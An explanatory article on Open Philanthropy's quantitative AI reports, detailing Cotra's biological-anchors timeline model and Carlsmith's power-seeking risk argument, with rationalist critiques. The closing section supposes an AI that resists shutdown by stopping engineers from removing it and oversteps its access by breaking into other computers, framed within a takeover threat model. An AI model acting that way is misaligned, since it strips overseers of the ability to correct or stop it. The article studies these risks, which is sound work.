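# Open Philanthropy's quantitative AI risk reports and the rationalist objections to their method

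## Open Philanthropy's reports and the people who objected to them

In 2020 and 2021, staff at Open Philanthropy, then one of the main funders of work on the dangers of advanced AI, published two long reports that gave numerical estimates for questions with very little data. Ajeya Cotra estimated when transformative AI would arrive, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She compared the computation needed to train such a system with quantities from biology. Joe Carlsmith estimated the probability that AI systems will permanently take power from humanity by 2070, with catastrophic results, by multiplying probabilities for six claims. Eliezer Yudkowsky, Nate Soares and other members of the rationalist community, a loose group of writers and researchers concerned with how to reason well, objected to both reports. They thought Cotra's dates were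 too late and Carlsmith's probability was too low, and they also criticized the methods.

### The funder and its worldview investigations

Open Philanthropy began as a partnership between GiveWell, which evaluates charities, and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz (GiveWell, 2017). It became independent in June 2017 and changed its name to Coefficient Giving on 18 November 2025 (Coefficient Giving, 2025).

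Open Philanthropy's co-founder Holden Karnofsky put its 2020 grants at over $200 million in *Our Progress in 2020 and Plans for 2021*. He and Berger put the 2021 total at over $400 million in *Our Progress in 2021 and Plans for 2022*. Most of that money went to causes other than AI, including GiveWell's top charities, farm animal welfare, criminal justice reform and biosecurity. But AI safety was a small field, and the blogger Scott Alexander guessed in Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* that Open Philanthropy's $20 billion was probably most of the money in it. Recipients of its grants included the Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence at Berkeley and a new centre on security and technology at Georgetown University.

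The term "transformative AI" comes from a 2016 Open Philanthropy post by Karnofsky. Luke Muehlhauser, in Open Philanthropy's *Our AI governance grantmaking so far*, stressed that the definition specifies the size of the effect but not the kind of system that produces it. For example, a few narrow programs would qualify if they automated nuclear command and caused a large war as a result.

The reports came out of a project that Karnofsky (2019) called "worldview investigations" in *Our Progress in 2018 and Plans for 2019*. Staff would pick out debatable views that drove the choice of causes, examine the arguments for and against each, and write them up so that outsiders could criticize them. His example was the view that transformative AI had a nontrivial likelihood of arriving by 2036. Karnofsky described these investigations as a key input into deciding which causes to fund, and expected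 to avoid major growth in total giving in the meantime.

Carlsmith joined at the start of 2019 and eventually led the team. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025), he recalled an early summary of its hypotheses, "AI soon, AI fast, AI big, AI bad". He also recalled an early aim, that a thoughtful person who did not trust the staff or their advisers should still be able to follow the organisation's views on AI and then either agree or point to the mistake. The model was GiveWell's public write-ups on the cost-effectiveness of bednets against malaria, which partly explains why the reports show every step and put a number on most of them. This approach proved hard to apply to AI. Karnofsky observed that each question drew on several fields and that the analyst would never be truly expert in any of them.

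Two related reports used other methods. Tom Davidson estimated when artificial general intelligence would arrive using "semi-informative priors", which are based on how long researchers have been trying and how often comparable efforts succeed. He paid little attention to how the technology works. David Roodman fitted a mathematical model to the long-run history of economic growth and examined what it implied for the future.

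Cotra and Carlsmith both published their reports as drafts, and neither spoke for the organisation. Cotra (2020), in *Draft report on AI timelines*, warned that her conclusions did not yet reflect Open Philanthropy's "institutional view" and asked readers not to share her graphs on social media. Carlsmith, announcing his own report in *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* (2021), described its contents as his "rough, unstable" personal views. These caveats deserve some weight, but Alexander pointed out in his Astral Codex Ten essay that Cotra's supposedly informal document ran to 169 pages and would probably affect millions of dollars in funding. Roodman, a colleague, wrote a critical review of Cotra's draft in April 2020, months before she released it, and a later post, *Roodman's Thoughts on Biological Anchors*, drew attention to his review.

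Cotra and Carlsmith have both since left Open Philanthropy. According to METR's *Ajeya Cotra* page, Cotra led Open Philanthropy's technical AI safety programme in 2024 and now assesses the risk of losing control of AI systems at METR, a non-profit that measures what such systems can do. According to Forethought's *Joe Carlsmith* page, Carlsmith works at the AI company Anthropic on its constitution, a document about the character and conduct of its model Claude.

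### The objectors

"Rationalist" here refers to the community that grew up around LessWrong, a website Yudkowsky started in 2009 for essays on probability, cognitive bias and, from early on, the danger of machines more intelligent than people. Yudkowsky had already co-founded the organisation now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which spent most of its history on the technical problem of making such machines safe. Soares ran MIRI when the two reports appeared.

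These critics prefer a causal model to a sum of estimated inputs. They want an account of how something works, from which the forecast follows. For example, one engineer assessing an old bridge might look up how often each type of part fails and combine the rates. Another might find a crack in a girder, work out that every lorry widens it, and say the bridge will come down unless somebody closes it to traffic. The second engineer may never produce a table of probabilities, and would consider the first one's table irrelevant.

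In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Soares (2021) praised the report as clear and well-reasoned, then set out "my model of the world" before discussing particular disagreements. In that model, a sufficiently capable AI could defeat everyone else outright. Whether a system can do so depends mainly on the quality of its thinking, and its ability can jump as its thinking improves. For example, someone who understands 90% of how to build a working nanomachine does not get 90% of a nanomachine's effects. Soares offered these points as background facts that were roughly true as far as he could tell, not as a single argument in which every step must hold.

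Rob Bensinger, Soares's colleague at MIRI, put the attitude more bluntly in the discussion under Carlsmith's announcement. He wrote that the world looked to him like one in which the catastrophe happens unless some surprise intervenes. Ben Pace, who works on LessWrong, doubted in the same thread that six steps with six probabilities could produce any insight. He wrote that the philosopher Nick Bostrom gets his results by examining a single argument until some part of it fails, and that he could not think of anyone he admired who worked as Carlsmith did.

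Carlsmith answered that his aim was more modest than a great insight. He wanted to evaluate an argument that many people already took seriously, in a form that let them say which step they disputed and by how much. He added that Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* also makes a many-step argument but gives no probabilities, so a reader cannot tell how likely Bostrom thinks doom is. This seems right, although a causal story can show that several steps have a common cause, which a list of separate estimates tends to hide. Such a story still gives an outsider much less to check.

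The two camps knew each other. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, thanked both Soares and Yudkowsky for "input on earlier stages of this project" and cited Yudkowsky's warning about arguments in stages. Cotra posted her draft on LessWrong and asked for feedback there. Open Philanthropy also gave grants to the Center for Applied Rationality, a training organisation with roots in the same community. Soares agreed with Carlsmith that the risk was at least 5%. Neither side supports the view, held by some people outside these circles, that the whole worry is misplaced.

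### Credences, chains and FLOP

A *credence* is a person's degree of belief in a claim, stated as a probability. Someone travelling to an island may have a credence of 80% that the train to the port will run on time. Over many such statements, one can check whether the events the traveller called 80% likely happened about 80% of the time, but one train's arrival can't show whether 80% was correct. Transformative AI will arrive once or not at all, which is part of why the disputes over it last so long.

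A *conditional probability* is the probability of one claim on the assumption that another is true. Suppose the ferry to the island sails on 85% of days, but the storms that delay the train also keep the ferry in port. When the train is on time the ferry sails 95% of the time; when the train is late, only 45%. The 95% is the probability of a sailing conditional on a punctual train, and a vertical bar is the usual notation for "given that":

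P(ferry sails | train on time) = 0.95

A *conjunctive* argument needs every one of its claims to be true. If the traveller must have both a punctual train and a ferry to arrive tonight, the probability of arriving is

P(train on time) × P(ferry sails | train on time) = 0.80 × 0.95 = 0.76.

A traveller who forgets about the storms and multiplies by the everyday figure of 85% gets 0.68. This is too low because the traveller should have multiplied by the conditional probability instead.

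The conclusion of a *disjunctive* argument holds if any one of its claims is true. The traveller's partner, who wants to book a room at the port just in case, needs only a late train or a cancelled ferry to be right, and the probability of at least one of these on the same evening is 1 − 0.76 = 0.24. Gregory Lewis, a commenter with forecasting experience, argued under Carlsmith's announcement that if an AI catastrophe requires all of several things, safety requires only that one of them fail. He added that it is not obvious which framing misleads people more. A long chain of requirements can make an outcome look too unlikely, and a list of several routes that are not too improbable can make it look nearly certain.

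*FLOP*, short for floating-point operation, is one arithmetic operation by a computer. A shop till that adds up twenty prices performs nineteen additions, or nineteen FLOP. FLOP measures total work, as litres measure volume, while FLOP per second measures the rate of work. A Japanese supercomputer that Alexander used for comparison in his Astral Codex Ten essay performs about 10^17 FLOP per second, or 3.6 × 10^20 FLOP in an hour. The unit matters here because Cotra treated computation as a key bottleneck to AI progress, according to Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors*.

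### The main documents, 2016 to 2026

- **2016.** Karnofsky publishes Open Philanthropy's early views on advanced AI, with a probability of at least 10% for transformative AI within twenty years. Yudkowsky publishes his essay on the "multiple-stage fallacy", the warning that Carlsmith later cites.
- **April 2019.** Karnofsky announces the worldview investigations.
- **September 2020.** Cotra posts her draft report on AI timelines.
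- **March 2021.** Davidson's report on semi-informative priors appears.
- **April 2021.** Carlsmith releases his draft on power-seeking AI, with an estimate of about 5%.
- **November 2021.** Soares publishes his comments on it, with Carlsmith's replies.
- **December 2021.** Yudkowsky attacks Cotra's approach in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines: The Trick That Never Works*.
- **February 2022.** Alexander summarises that dispute for a wider readership.
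- **May 2022.** Carlsmith adds a note raising his estimate to above 10%.
- **August 2022.** Cotra publishes an update that moves her own dates earlier.
- **August 2023.** Open Philanthropy awards $225,000 in an essay contest on its AI views, and names the recipients in *AI Worldviews Contest Winners*.
- **September 2025.** Yudkowsky and Soares publish their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.
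- **February 2026.** Alexander returns to Cotra's forecast in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*

### A faulty method and a faulty input

A quantitative AI risk report can use a sound method and still reach a wrong estimate because one of its inputs is wrong. In that case, the remedy is to correct the input and keep the method. Because an unsound method can also produce an accurate estimate by chance, the accuracy of a single estimate is poor evidence about the method behind it.

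People can also mistake bad inputs for a bad method in AI forecasts, as the comments on Carlsmith's report show. In an appendix, Carlsmith restated his argument with three premises instead of six and gave them probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, which multiply to about 5%. Soares gave the same three premises 85%, 95% and 95%, which multiply to 77%. He thought that working in stages had lowered even his own number somewhat. But both men multiplied in the same way, so they disagree about the inputs, and if Carlsmith's 5% is badly wrong, the multiplication is not necessarily at fault.

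Bensinger instead judged the method by its answer. If the catastrophe is coming, he wrote, careful study should not leave anyone 94% confident that it isn't, so such a result points to a mistake in methodology. He also gave the obvious reply, that someone about to draw a ball from an urn with seventeen colours should expect not to draw magenta, however long they study the urn. If there are equal numbers of each colour, the chance of magenta is one in seventeen, or about 6%, and a person who says so and then draws magenta has made no mistake.

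The distinction is easier to apply to Cotra's report because she drew a similar one herself. She told readers that she had worked mostly on the high-level structure of her framework and that many of the inputs were still "very much in flux". Anyone can compare an input such as the price of computation with what happened afterwards, put the corrected value into her model, and see how far the date moves. If the date is still wrong after every measurable input has been corrected, there is more reason to suspect the structure. A correct date would not prove that the inputs were right, because errors in two of them can cancel out.

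## How the biological anchors report computes a date

Cotra's model has four main inputs: the computation needed to train a transformative AI with the methods of 2020, the rate at which better algorithms reduce that amount, the price of computation, and the largest sum anyone will spend on one training run. Training is the process that adjusts a neural network, the kind of program behind most modern AI, until it does its task well. The model's date is the first year *t* in which

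spending(t) × FLOP per dollar(t) ≥ 2020 requirement × remaining fraction after algorithmic progress(t)

The left-hand side is the computation the best-funded developer can afford, which grows as budgets rise and chips get cheaper. The right-hand side is the computation the developer needs, which shrinks as researchers find more efficient methods.

The resulting date is the year in which enough computation becomes affordable, which may differ from the year in which somebody builds transformative AI. Cotra modelled one route, in which a developer trains a single very large model and many copies of it then transform the world. In his 2022 essay for Astral Codex Ten, Alexander noted that she thought a collection of interacting systems might be more likely. But the cost of a single training run is easier to estimate. The date could be too late, because someone may find a cheaper way to build transformative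 AI, or too early, because computation may not be the only obstacle. Cotra compromised by treating it as a central estimate.

Epoch AI lists several reasons for concentrating on computation. Many techniques that now work well had existed for decades before researchers had the computing power to make them competitive. Computation use had grown about ten-billion-fold since 2010, while algorithmic efficiency had improved 44-fold since 2012. Models also improved in a fairly regular way as developers used more computation to train them. A more practical reason is that computation has a standard unit, while "data" and "algorithms" don't.

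### How much computation the brain does

Only the 2020 requirement, the amount of computation needed to train a transformative AI with 2020 algorithms, is estimated from biology. Nobody had trained such an AI, so Cotra could not measure this directly. She used the human brain as proof that general intelligence is possible and as a guide to how much computation it needs.

Her figure for the brain came from a separate report that Carlsmith wrote for Open Philanthropy in 2020. According to Astral Codex Ten, he concluded that the brain probably performs between 10^13 and 10^17 FLOP per second. This was partly because most of the experts gave numbers in that range, and partly because of a simple count. The brain has about 10^15 synapses, the junctions between nerve cells. Each one passes on a signal about once per second, and handling a signal takes perhaps one FLOP:

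10^15 synapses × 1 signal per second × 1 FLOP per signal = 10^15 FLOP per second

The main doubt is whether a signal amounts to only one FLOP, since some computation may also happen inside the branches of the nerve cells. Carlsmith's range allows for much of this, because its upper end is ten thousand times its lower end.

Cotra then considered whether an artificial system would need more or less computation than a brain to do the same work. She compared human designs with their natural counterparts, and existing AI systems with animals of similar computing power. For example, she judged that AlphaStar, a DeepMind program that plays the video game StarCraft, used about as much computation as a honeybee and was about as impressive. Alexander said he did not know what this meant. Cotra concluded that an artificial system would need about ten times as much computation as a brain, which raises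 the estimate to 10^16 FLOP per second.

A large supercomputer could already exceed that rate in 2020, which was enough to run a brain-sized model, but training one takes far more computation.

### From running a model to training one

Training a neural network adjusts numbers called parameters. Cotra assumed that a network performs about ten FLOP per second for each parameter, so one that performs 10^16 FLOP per second would have about 10^15 parameters. GPT-3, the largest language model OpenAI had released at the time, had about 10^11. Larger networks need more training data, and Cotra used measurements from past machine-learning projects to estimate how much more.

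To compare data of different kinds, she counted it in "subjective seconds". One subjective second is the time a model takes to process as much data as a person takes in during one second. For a language model this is about three or four words, since people read at roughly that speed. The training requirement then has three factors:

training FLOP = FLOP per subjective second × horizon length × number of data points

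Horizon length is the amount of data needed to tell whether a small change to the model has made it better or worse. If the task is to answer a true-or-false question about a sentence, reading the sentence may be enough, and the horizon is a few seconds. If the task is to run a company, it may take years to find out whether a change in strategy helped. (METR's "time horizon", a later measure of the length of task that an AI system can complete, is a different quantity.)

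Alexander gives Cotra's result as roughly *H* × 10^30 FLOP for a horizon of *H* subjective seconds. At 10^16 FLOP per subjective second, that is enough for 10^14 data points of *H* seconds each. Even at one second each, they add up to about three million years of experience.

Because *H* multiplies everything else, a horizon a thousand times longer means a thousand times more computation. Nobody knows which horizon a transformative AI would need. A system might learn to write books by learning to write good sentences, in which case a short horizon is enough. But if the only useful feedback is whether the whole book is any good, each lesson takes far longer. Cotra therefore made three anchors, one each for short horizons of 1 to 10^3 subjective seconds (up to about 17 minutes), medium horizons of 10^3 to 10^6 (up to about 12 days), and long horizons of 10^6 to 10^9 (up to about 32 years).

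Within each range she spread the probability evenly over orders of magnitude, so the middle of the short range is 10^1.5, or about 32 seconds. Multiplying the three midpoints by 10^30 gives about 3 × 10^31, 3 × 10^34 and 3 × 10^37 FLOP. Summaries of the report disagree partly because Alexander's figures of 10^30, 10^33 and 10^36 correspond to the bottom of each range, while other summaries round the midpoints up or down.

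### The lifetime, evolution and genome anchors

The neural-network anchors use the brain's speed and take everything else from machine learning. Cotra added three anchors that take more from biology.

For the *lifetime* anchor, Cotra treated growing up as a training run. A person reaches the age of 32 after about 10^9 seconds, and a brain running at 10^15 FLOP per second performs about 10^24 FLOP in that time. This was only slightly more than OpenAI had used to train GPT-3, so if the estimate were right, somebody should have produced human-level AI with little deliberate effort. Epoch AI reports that Cotra considered the figure far too low for this sort of reason, and also because human designs usually perform worse than nature's at first. She used her own judgment to set the anchor's median at about 10^28 FLOP, ten thousand times the biological figure.

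A newborn's brain isn't blank, however, because natural selection has already shaped it. The *evolution* anchor counts the computation in every nervous system since the first neurons appeared. In Alexander's version of the sum, nervous systems have existed for 10^16 seconds, about 10^20 animals were alive at any moment, and each performed about 10^5 FLOP per second:

10^16 × 10^20 × 10^5 = 10^41 FLOP

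This treats the average animal as a nematode, a tiny worm, because larger animals are too rare to affect the total much.

When Alexander returned to the subject in Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* in 2026, he put the same anchor at 10^45 FLOP. Cotra's own text and Epoch AI's summary both give a median of about 10^41, so the later figure appears to be a mistake. It may come from the debate about the anchor. *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report* lists 10^45 as the estimate of Ege Erdil, a participant, for simulating the whole Earth along with its animals. Cotra counted only the neurons, although evolution also needed an environment in which to test them. The same list includes an estimate of 10^60 for simulating the Earth molecule by molecule, and an objection from the other direction by Marius Hobbhahn, an AI researcher, who thought that evolution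 searches so inefficiently that the anchor deserved a weight of only 3%.

The *genome* anchor lies between these extremes. Evolution searched through genomes, which are much smaller than brains and contain the instructions for growing them, and perhaps human researchers could do something similar. Cotra based the number of parameters on the size of the human genome, about 7.5 × 10^8 bytes, and combined it with the brain's speed and a horizon of years, since a genome gets its feedback only after an animal has lived. Alexander found this even stranger than counting worms. He pointed out that the Japanese canopy plant has a genome fifty times larger than ours, and that much of the human genome has nothing to do with intelligence.

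The medians below come from the report's section on algorithmic progress, and the weights from Alexander's summary.

| Anchor | What it measures | Median FLOP with 2020 methods | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | Computation by one brain from birth to age 32, adjusted upwards | 10^28 | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | Training a brain-sized network with feedback after seconds or minutes | 10^31 | 20% |
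| Neural network, medium horizon | The same, with feedback after hours or days | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | The same, with feedback after weeks to decades | 10^38 | 15% |
| Genome | Training a network with as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 3 × 10^33 | 10% |
| Evolution | Computation in all nervous systems since the first neurons | 10^41 | 10% |
| None of these | Every anchor is much too low | no figure | 10% |

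Epoch AI gives 10^32 for the short horizon, 10^37 for the long one and 10^33 for the genome. It also swaps two of the weights, putting 15% on the short horizon and 20% on the long one. The figures may differ partly because Cotra was still revising the draft when Rohin Shah summarised it for the Alignment Newsletter. Shah warned that his figures might already be out of date. The swap changes the final probability for any year by at most five percentage points, because it moves only 5% of the weight from one anchor to another.

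### Algorithmic progress

The requirement in the table assumes 2020 methods. Researchers keep finding ways to reach the same performance with less computation, and Cotra's main evidence for how quickly they do so was a 2020 study by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown, then at OpenAI.

Hernandez and Brown studied image classifiers, programs that identify what is in a picture. They started with AlexNet, a 2012 classifier that performed unusually well on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. They then retrained leading models from the following years until each matched AlexNet's performance, and recorded the FLOP this required. There were six models in total. The 2019 model, EfficientNet-B0, needed about 44 times less computation than AlexNet, which means the requirement halved about every 16 months. They also cited a similar trend in software for mixed integer programming, a type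 of optimisation problem. With the hardware held fixed, the time needed to solve a standard set of problems halved about every 13 months between 1996 and 2017.

Cotra assumed slower progress than this, with the requirement halving every two to three and a half years depending on the anchor. She reasoned that image classification is a narrow task with a clear score, so many researchers can work directly on improving that score. They can't do this for transformative AI because none exists to measure. Progress on it would have to come as a side effect of work on other tasks, and might need separate advances in vision, language and movement.

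She also limited how much better algorithms could reduce the 2020 requirement. The maximum reduction was a factor of about 100 for the lifetime and short-horizon anchors, 1,000 for the medium-horizon and genome anchors, 10,000 for the long-horizon anchor and 100,000 for the evolution anchor. Hadshar (2023), in *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, quotes her explanation that she set these limits separately because a requirement that is already low probably has less waste left to remove.

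### The price of computation and the largest budget

Cotra estimated that a dollar bought about 10^17 FLOP in 2020. She based this estimate on the rental price of Nvidia's V100 chip, about $1 an hour, and assumed that developers used about a third of its theoretical speed. She expected the price of computation to halve every 2.5 years and to level off after falling by six orders of magnitude.

The recent trend was slower, with one halving every three to four years according to Alexander. Cotra gave it only some weight because the faster trend had lasted much longer and had survived changes in the underlying technology, and because Nvidia's next chip, the A100, looked like a large improvement. She expected a further one-off gain of about sixfold from designing chips specifically for machine learning, and thought that new technologies such as optical computing might help later.

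To forecast spending, Cotra started with the most expensive training runs of the time, which cost a few million dollars, and extrapolated to $1 billion in 2025. The cost of the largest run would have to double about every six months, an increase she thought companies such as Google could afford. She assumed much slower growth after 2025.

Cotra arrived at the slower rate by working backwards from 2040. A company that believed it could train a transformative model would have an enormous incentive to spend. Microsoft and Alphabet each held more than $100 billion in cash at the end of 2019, and companies of that size could also borrow against their value. She guessed that such a company could spend hundreds of billions of dollars on the whole project by 2040. Salaries, data and smaller experiments would take part of the money, leaving about $100 billion for the final training run. Going from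 $1 billion to $100 billion in fifteen years means doubling roughly every two years.

Growth could not continue at that rate forever, so she limited a single run to 1% of the GDP of the largest national economy, which she assumed would grow by 3% a year. She compared this limit with the Manhattan Project, which cost about 1.7% of one year's GDP over five years, and the Apollo programme, which cost about 3.6% over its four peak years. The limit is therefore generous for a private company but modest for a government with a strong motive to spend.

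### One anchor worked through

The medium-horizon anchor has the largest weight. Its median training requirement is 3 × 10^34 FLOP, about a hundred billion times what OpenAI used to train GPT-3. At 2020 prices, a training run of that size would have cost $300,000 trillion.

The compute requirement halves every two years until it has fallen a thousandfold. FLOP per dollar starts at 10^17 in 2020 and doubles every 2.5 years. Spending starts at $1 billion in 2025 and doubles every two years until it reaches 1% of US GDP, which was about $21 trillion in 2020. The figures below simplify Cotra's model by holding each trend's rate constant until it reaches its limit.

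| Year | Largest budget | FLOP per dollar | Affordable FLOP | Required FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | $1 billion | 4 × 10^17 | 4 × 10^26 | 5 × 10^33 |
| 2030 | $5.7 billion | 1.6 × 10^18 | 9 × 10^27 | 9 × 10^32 |
| 2035 | $32 billion | 6.4 × 10^18 | 2 × 10^29 | 1.7 × 10^32 |
| 2040 | $180 billion | 2.6 × 10^19 | 4.6 × 10^30 | 3 × 10^31 |
| 2044 | $430 billion | 7.8 × 10^19 | 3.3 × 10^31 | 3 × 10^31 |

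In 2025 the developer can afford less than a ten-millionth of the computation it needs. By 2040 it can afford about a sixth. The requirement then stops falling, and the budget reaches its limit a few years later, but chips keep getting cheaper, and in 2044 the developer can afford all the computation it needs.

If the budget doubles every two years, it reaches $180 billion in 2040, somewhat more than Cotra's $100 billion. If it reaches $100 billion in 2040 instead, the date moves to 2045. Hadshar lists the doubling time in Cotra's spreadsheet as 2.5 years, which gives a date of 2046. The full model also gradually slows spending growth as spending approaches the limit, which pushes dates later.

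Repeating the simplified calculation for the other medians gives the following years.

| Anchor | Requirement halves every | Largest total reduction | Year affordable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 3.5 years | 100-fold | 2028 |
| Short horizon | 3 years | 100-fold | 2036 |
| Genome | 3 years | 1,000-fold | 2043 |
| Medium horizon | 2 years | 1,000-fold | 2044 |
| Long horizon | 2 years | 10,000-fold | 2063 |
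| Evolution | 2 years | 100,000-fold | after 2100 |

Going from a short to a medium horizon multiplies the compute requirement by about three thousand and delays the date by eight years. Going from medium to long multiplies it by a similar factor but adds nineteen years, because the trends slow down. While budgets, chips and algorithms are all improving at full speed, a tenfold increase in the requirement takes about two and a half years to meet. Once the budget can grow only with GDP and algorithms have reached their limit, the same increase takes seven or eight years.

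The anchors differ by many orders of magnitude, yet four of the six gave dates within twenty years of 2050, roughly when other forecasters expected human-level AI. This made Alexander uneasy, and he wondered whether the agreement was a sign of truth or a reason for suspicion. Much of it follows from the arithmetic, because when affordable computation grows exponentially, even very large differences in the amount required change the date by only a few decades. The four dates near 2050 are therefore weak evidence that any of the anchors is right.

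### From six anchors to one probability

So far each anchor has had a single requirement, but Cotra gave each a probability distribution spread over many orders of magnitude. For any year, one can ask what share of an anchor's distribution has become affordable. In 2044, on the simplified figures, the share for the medium horizon is one half, because that is when its median comes within reach. The overall probability for a year is the weighted sum of these shares:

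P(affordable by year t) = Σ weight of anchor × P(affordable by year t | that anchor is right)

Suppose that by some year the shares are 95% for the lifetime anchor, 70% for the short horizon, 40% for the medium, 10% for the long, 45% for the genome and 5% for evolution. (These are invented numbers.) With the weights in the table, the sum is

0.05 × 0.95 + 0.20 × 0.70 + 0.30 × 0.40 + 0.15 × 0.10 + 0.10 × 0.45 + 0.10 × 0.05 ≈ 0.37

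With Epoch AI's weights for the short and long horizons, it is 0.34. The six anchors' weights add up to 90%, so if the remaining 10% contributes nothing, the total cannot exceed 90% in any year.

This is an average over rival hypotheses, at most one of which is right, so an anchor that looks absurd can't ruin the result by itself. If the evolution anchor were 10^45 instead of 10^41, the probability for any year could fall by at most ten percentage points. The probability for 2050 would barely change, because very little of that anchor's range is affordable by then.

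Cotra's result was a 10% chance by 2031, a 50% chance by 2052 and an almost 80% chance by 2100. She rounded the median to 2050 to avoid suggesting too much precision. In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (Cotra, 2022), she recalled that her estimates at the time also included about a 15% chance by 2036 and were close to what she believed all things considered. She wrote most of the report between May 2019 and July 2020, from shortly after OpenAI released GPT-2 to just after it released GPT-3.

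According to Epoch AI, she thought the model's probabilities were too high for early dates, because regulation or some other unforeseen obstacle could delay progress. She thought they were too low for late dates, because by then researchers would probably have found an approach that didn't depend on scaling up the methods of 2020.

### How far other inputs move the date

Cotra published a spreadsheet with the report so that readers could try their own assumptions. Alexander gave more weight to the lifetime anchor and reduced the spending limit from 1% of GDP to 0.1%. He also slowed GDP growth to 2% and the fall in the price of computation to one halving every 3.5 years, and assumed that better algorithms halve the computation needed every 1.5 years. The median moved from 2052 to about 2065, and he concluded that the changes didn't do much. But this is a weak test, because some of the changes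 make the date earlier and others later, so they partly cancel out.

Hadshar's analysis, written with the Forecasting Research Institute, moved the date much further. The institute had run a tournament in 2022 whose participants included 80 superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions in earlier tournaments. Some of its questions resembled Cotra's inputs, and 31 or 32 superforecasters answered each of these. At the median, they expected the largest training run by the end of 2024 to cost $35 million, such costs to double only every 8.4 years afterwards, and the price of computation to halve every 4.1 years. They were more optimistic than Cotra about algorithms, expecting the computation needed for a given performance on ImageNet to halve every 1.6 years. With these inputs, the probability of transformative AI by 2050 fell from about 46% to about 20%, and the median date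 moved to around 2090.

Most of the difference came from the growth of spending, followed by the price of computation. The comparison is rough, since none of the tournament questions matched Cotra's inputs exactly, and the $35 million was already too low when Hadshar wrote. Hadshar kept Cotra's anchors because the tournament had no question about them, but the superforecasters probably wouldn't have accepted them. Their inputs implied a 35% chance of transformative AI by 2070 in Cotra's model, but their median answer was 3.75% when the institute asked them directly, although that question defined transformative AI by a year of economic growth above 15%.

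So the model can produce a wide range of dates, and people disagree about whether this is a virtue. A commenter on Cotra's post releasing the draft compared the model to a climate model and said it assumed very little. For example, someone who thinks data is the bottleneck can still use it by raising the requirement and changing how fast it falls. This is a fair defence of the structure, but two people can also use the same model and get dates decades apart.

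### What Cotra considered the weak points

Epoch AI reports that Cotra saw horizon length as the largest source of uncertainty. The neural-network anchors carry 65% of the weight, and their horizons range from one second to more than thirty years. No experiment at the time could narrow that range much.

Hadshar quotes Cotra as saying that, of all the report's numbers, the hardware price forecasts were "the most likely to be knowably mistaken". Chip industry professionals regularly write detailed forecasts of this kind, but Cotra had not read them or interviewed any hardware experts. She considered her forecast reasonably solid until about 2040 and much less certain after that, a period that includes the report's median date of 2052.

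Cotra gave algorithmic progress the least attention of the four inputs, and wrote that she had done "very little research" into it. Apart from Hernandez and Brown's study, she knew of only one paper that tried to measure such progress systematically, a 2013 survey of six fields by Katja Grace. She didn't examine the survey in detail, partly because it mostly predated modern machine learning, and relied on a summary by Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who advised her on the report. He thought the survey was consistent with halving times of 13 to 36 months. Cotra then lengthened the halving times by judgment, and wrote that there was "massive room" for disagreement about how far to lengthen them, or whether to shorten them instead.

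The model gives the anchors wide distributions, but it uses a single rate for the fall in the price of computation and, for each anchor, a single rate for improvement in algorithms. Hobbhahn, quoted in Astral Codex Ten in 2026, argued that this makes the model overconfident. He seems to be right, since Cotra describes her doubts about hardware and algorithms in the text, but they don't widen her final distribution.

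Alexander later identified algorithmic progress as the input that contributed most to the forecast's error. In the worked example, the date depends on the limit to that progress as well as its rate. If the requirement for the medium-horizon anchor halves every 16 months, as Hernandez and Brown measured, but can still fall only a thousandfold, the date remains 2044 because algorithms reach their limit sooner. Without the limit, the same rate gives 2039.

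## How the power-seeking report computes a probability

Carlsmith reached his figure of about 5% by assigning a credence to each of six premises and multiplying the credences together. The last premise is that a permanent loss of human power to AI would be an *existential catastrophe*, an event that drastically reduces the value of the futures open to humanity. He chose 2070 as the deadline because he and many of his readers could expect to live to see whether he was right.

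Carlsmith began with a looser worry that making agents much more intelligent than ourselves is "playing with fire", given that human intelligence has let one species build Tokyo and the Large Hadron Collider. People often support this by pointing to chimpanzees, whose fate now depends on a more intelligent species. Carlsmith found the comparison suggestive but weak. Chimpanzees are far more intelligent than mice but have never controlled the fate of mice. They also had no say in how humans evolved, whereas people will decide a good deal about how they build AI. He wrote the six premises to make the worry specific enough to check.

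### What an APS system is

The argument concerns AI with three properties, which Carlsmith shortened to APS. *Advanced capability* means that the system outperforms the best humans at some tasks that bring real power today, such as scientific research, hacking, military strategy or persuasion. *Agentic planning* means that it makes and carries out plans in pursuit of objectives, using a model of the world. *Strategic awareness* means that this model is accurate enough for the system to predict the effects of gaining or losing power over people and the environment. For example, the system could predict about as well as a person what would happen if it had more computers or tried to stop people from switching it off.

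AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, plans its moves but is not an APS system, because it models only the Go board and so lacks strategic awareness. A language model that writes a business plan on request doesn't qualify either, unless it chooses its words to achieve an objective of its own. Several programs that would not qualify separately can together form an APS system. Carlsmith imagined three programs that jointly plan for a company as a chief executive would: one proposes plans, another predicts how much each would earn, and a third predicts whether a panel of judges would find them legal and ethical.

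Carlsmith set the capability bar for APS systems lower than human-level AI or superintelligence, and admitted that some systems above it might not be very threatening. A low bar makes it more likely that somebody can build an APS system by 2070, but less likely that any given one could overpower humanity.

### Why different goals give a reason to seek power

Carlsmith called behaviour *misaligned* if it is unintended and results from a problem with the system's objectives. A misaligned AI is like an employee who cleverly steals from the company, succeeding at something the employer didn't want, rather than one who fails at the job by giving a bad presentation.

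Most misalignment would not threaten humanity. Suppose an AI runs an electrical grid for two towns, and a flaw in its objectives makes it supply only town A during certain storms. People in town B may suffer badly, but engineers can replace the system. It is much worse if the AI breaks into other computers to improve its calculations, or prevents the engineers from removing it. Either action would help keep the lights on in town A, even though the AI's objective has nothing to do with controlling people.

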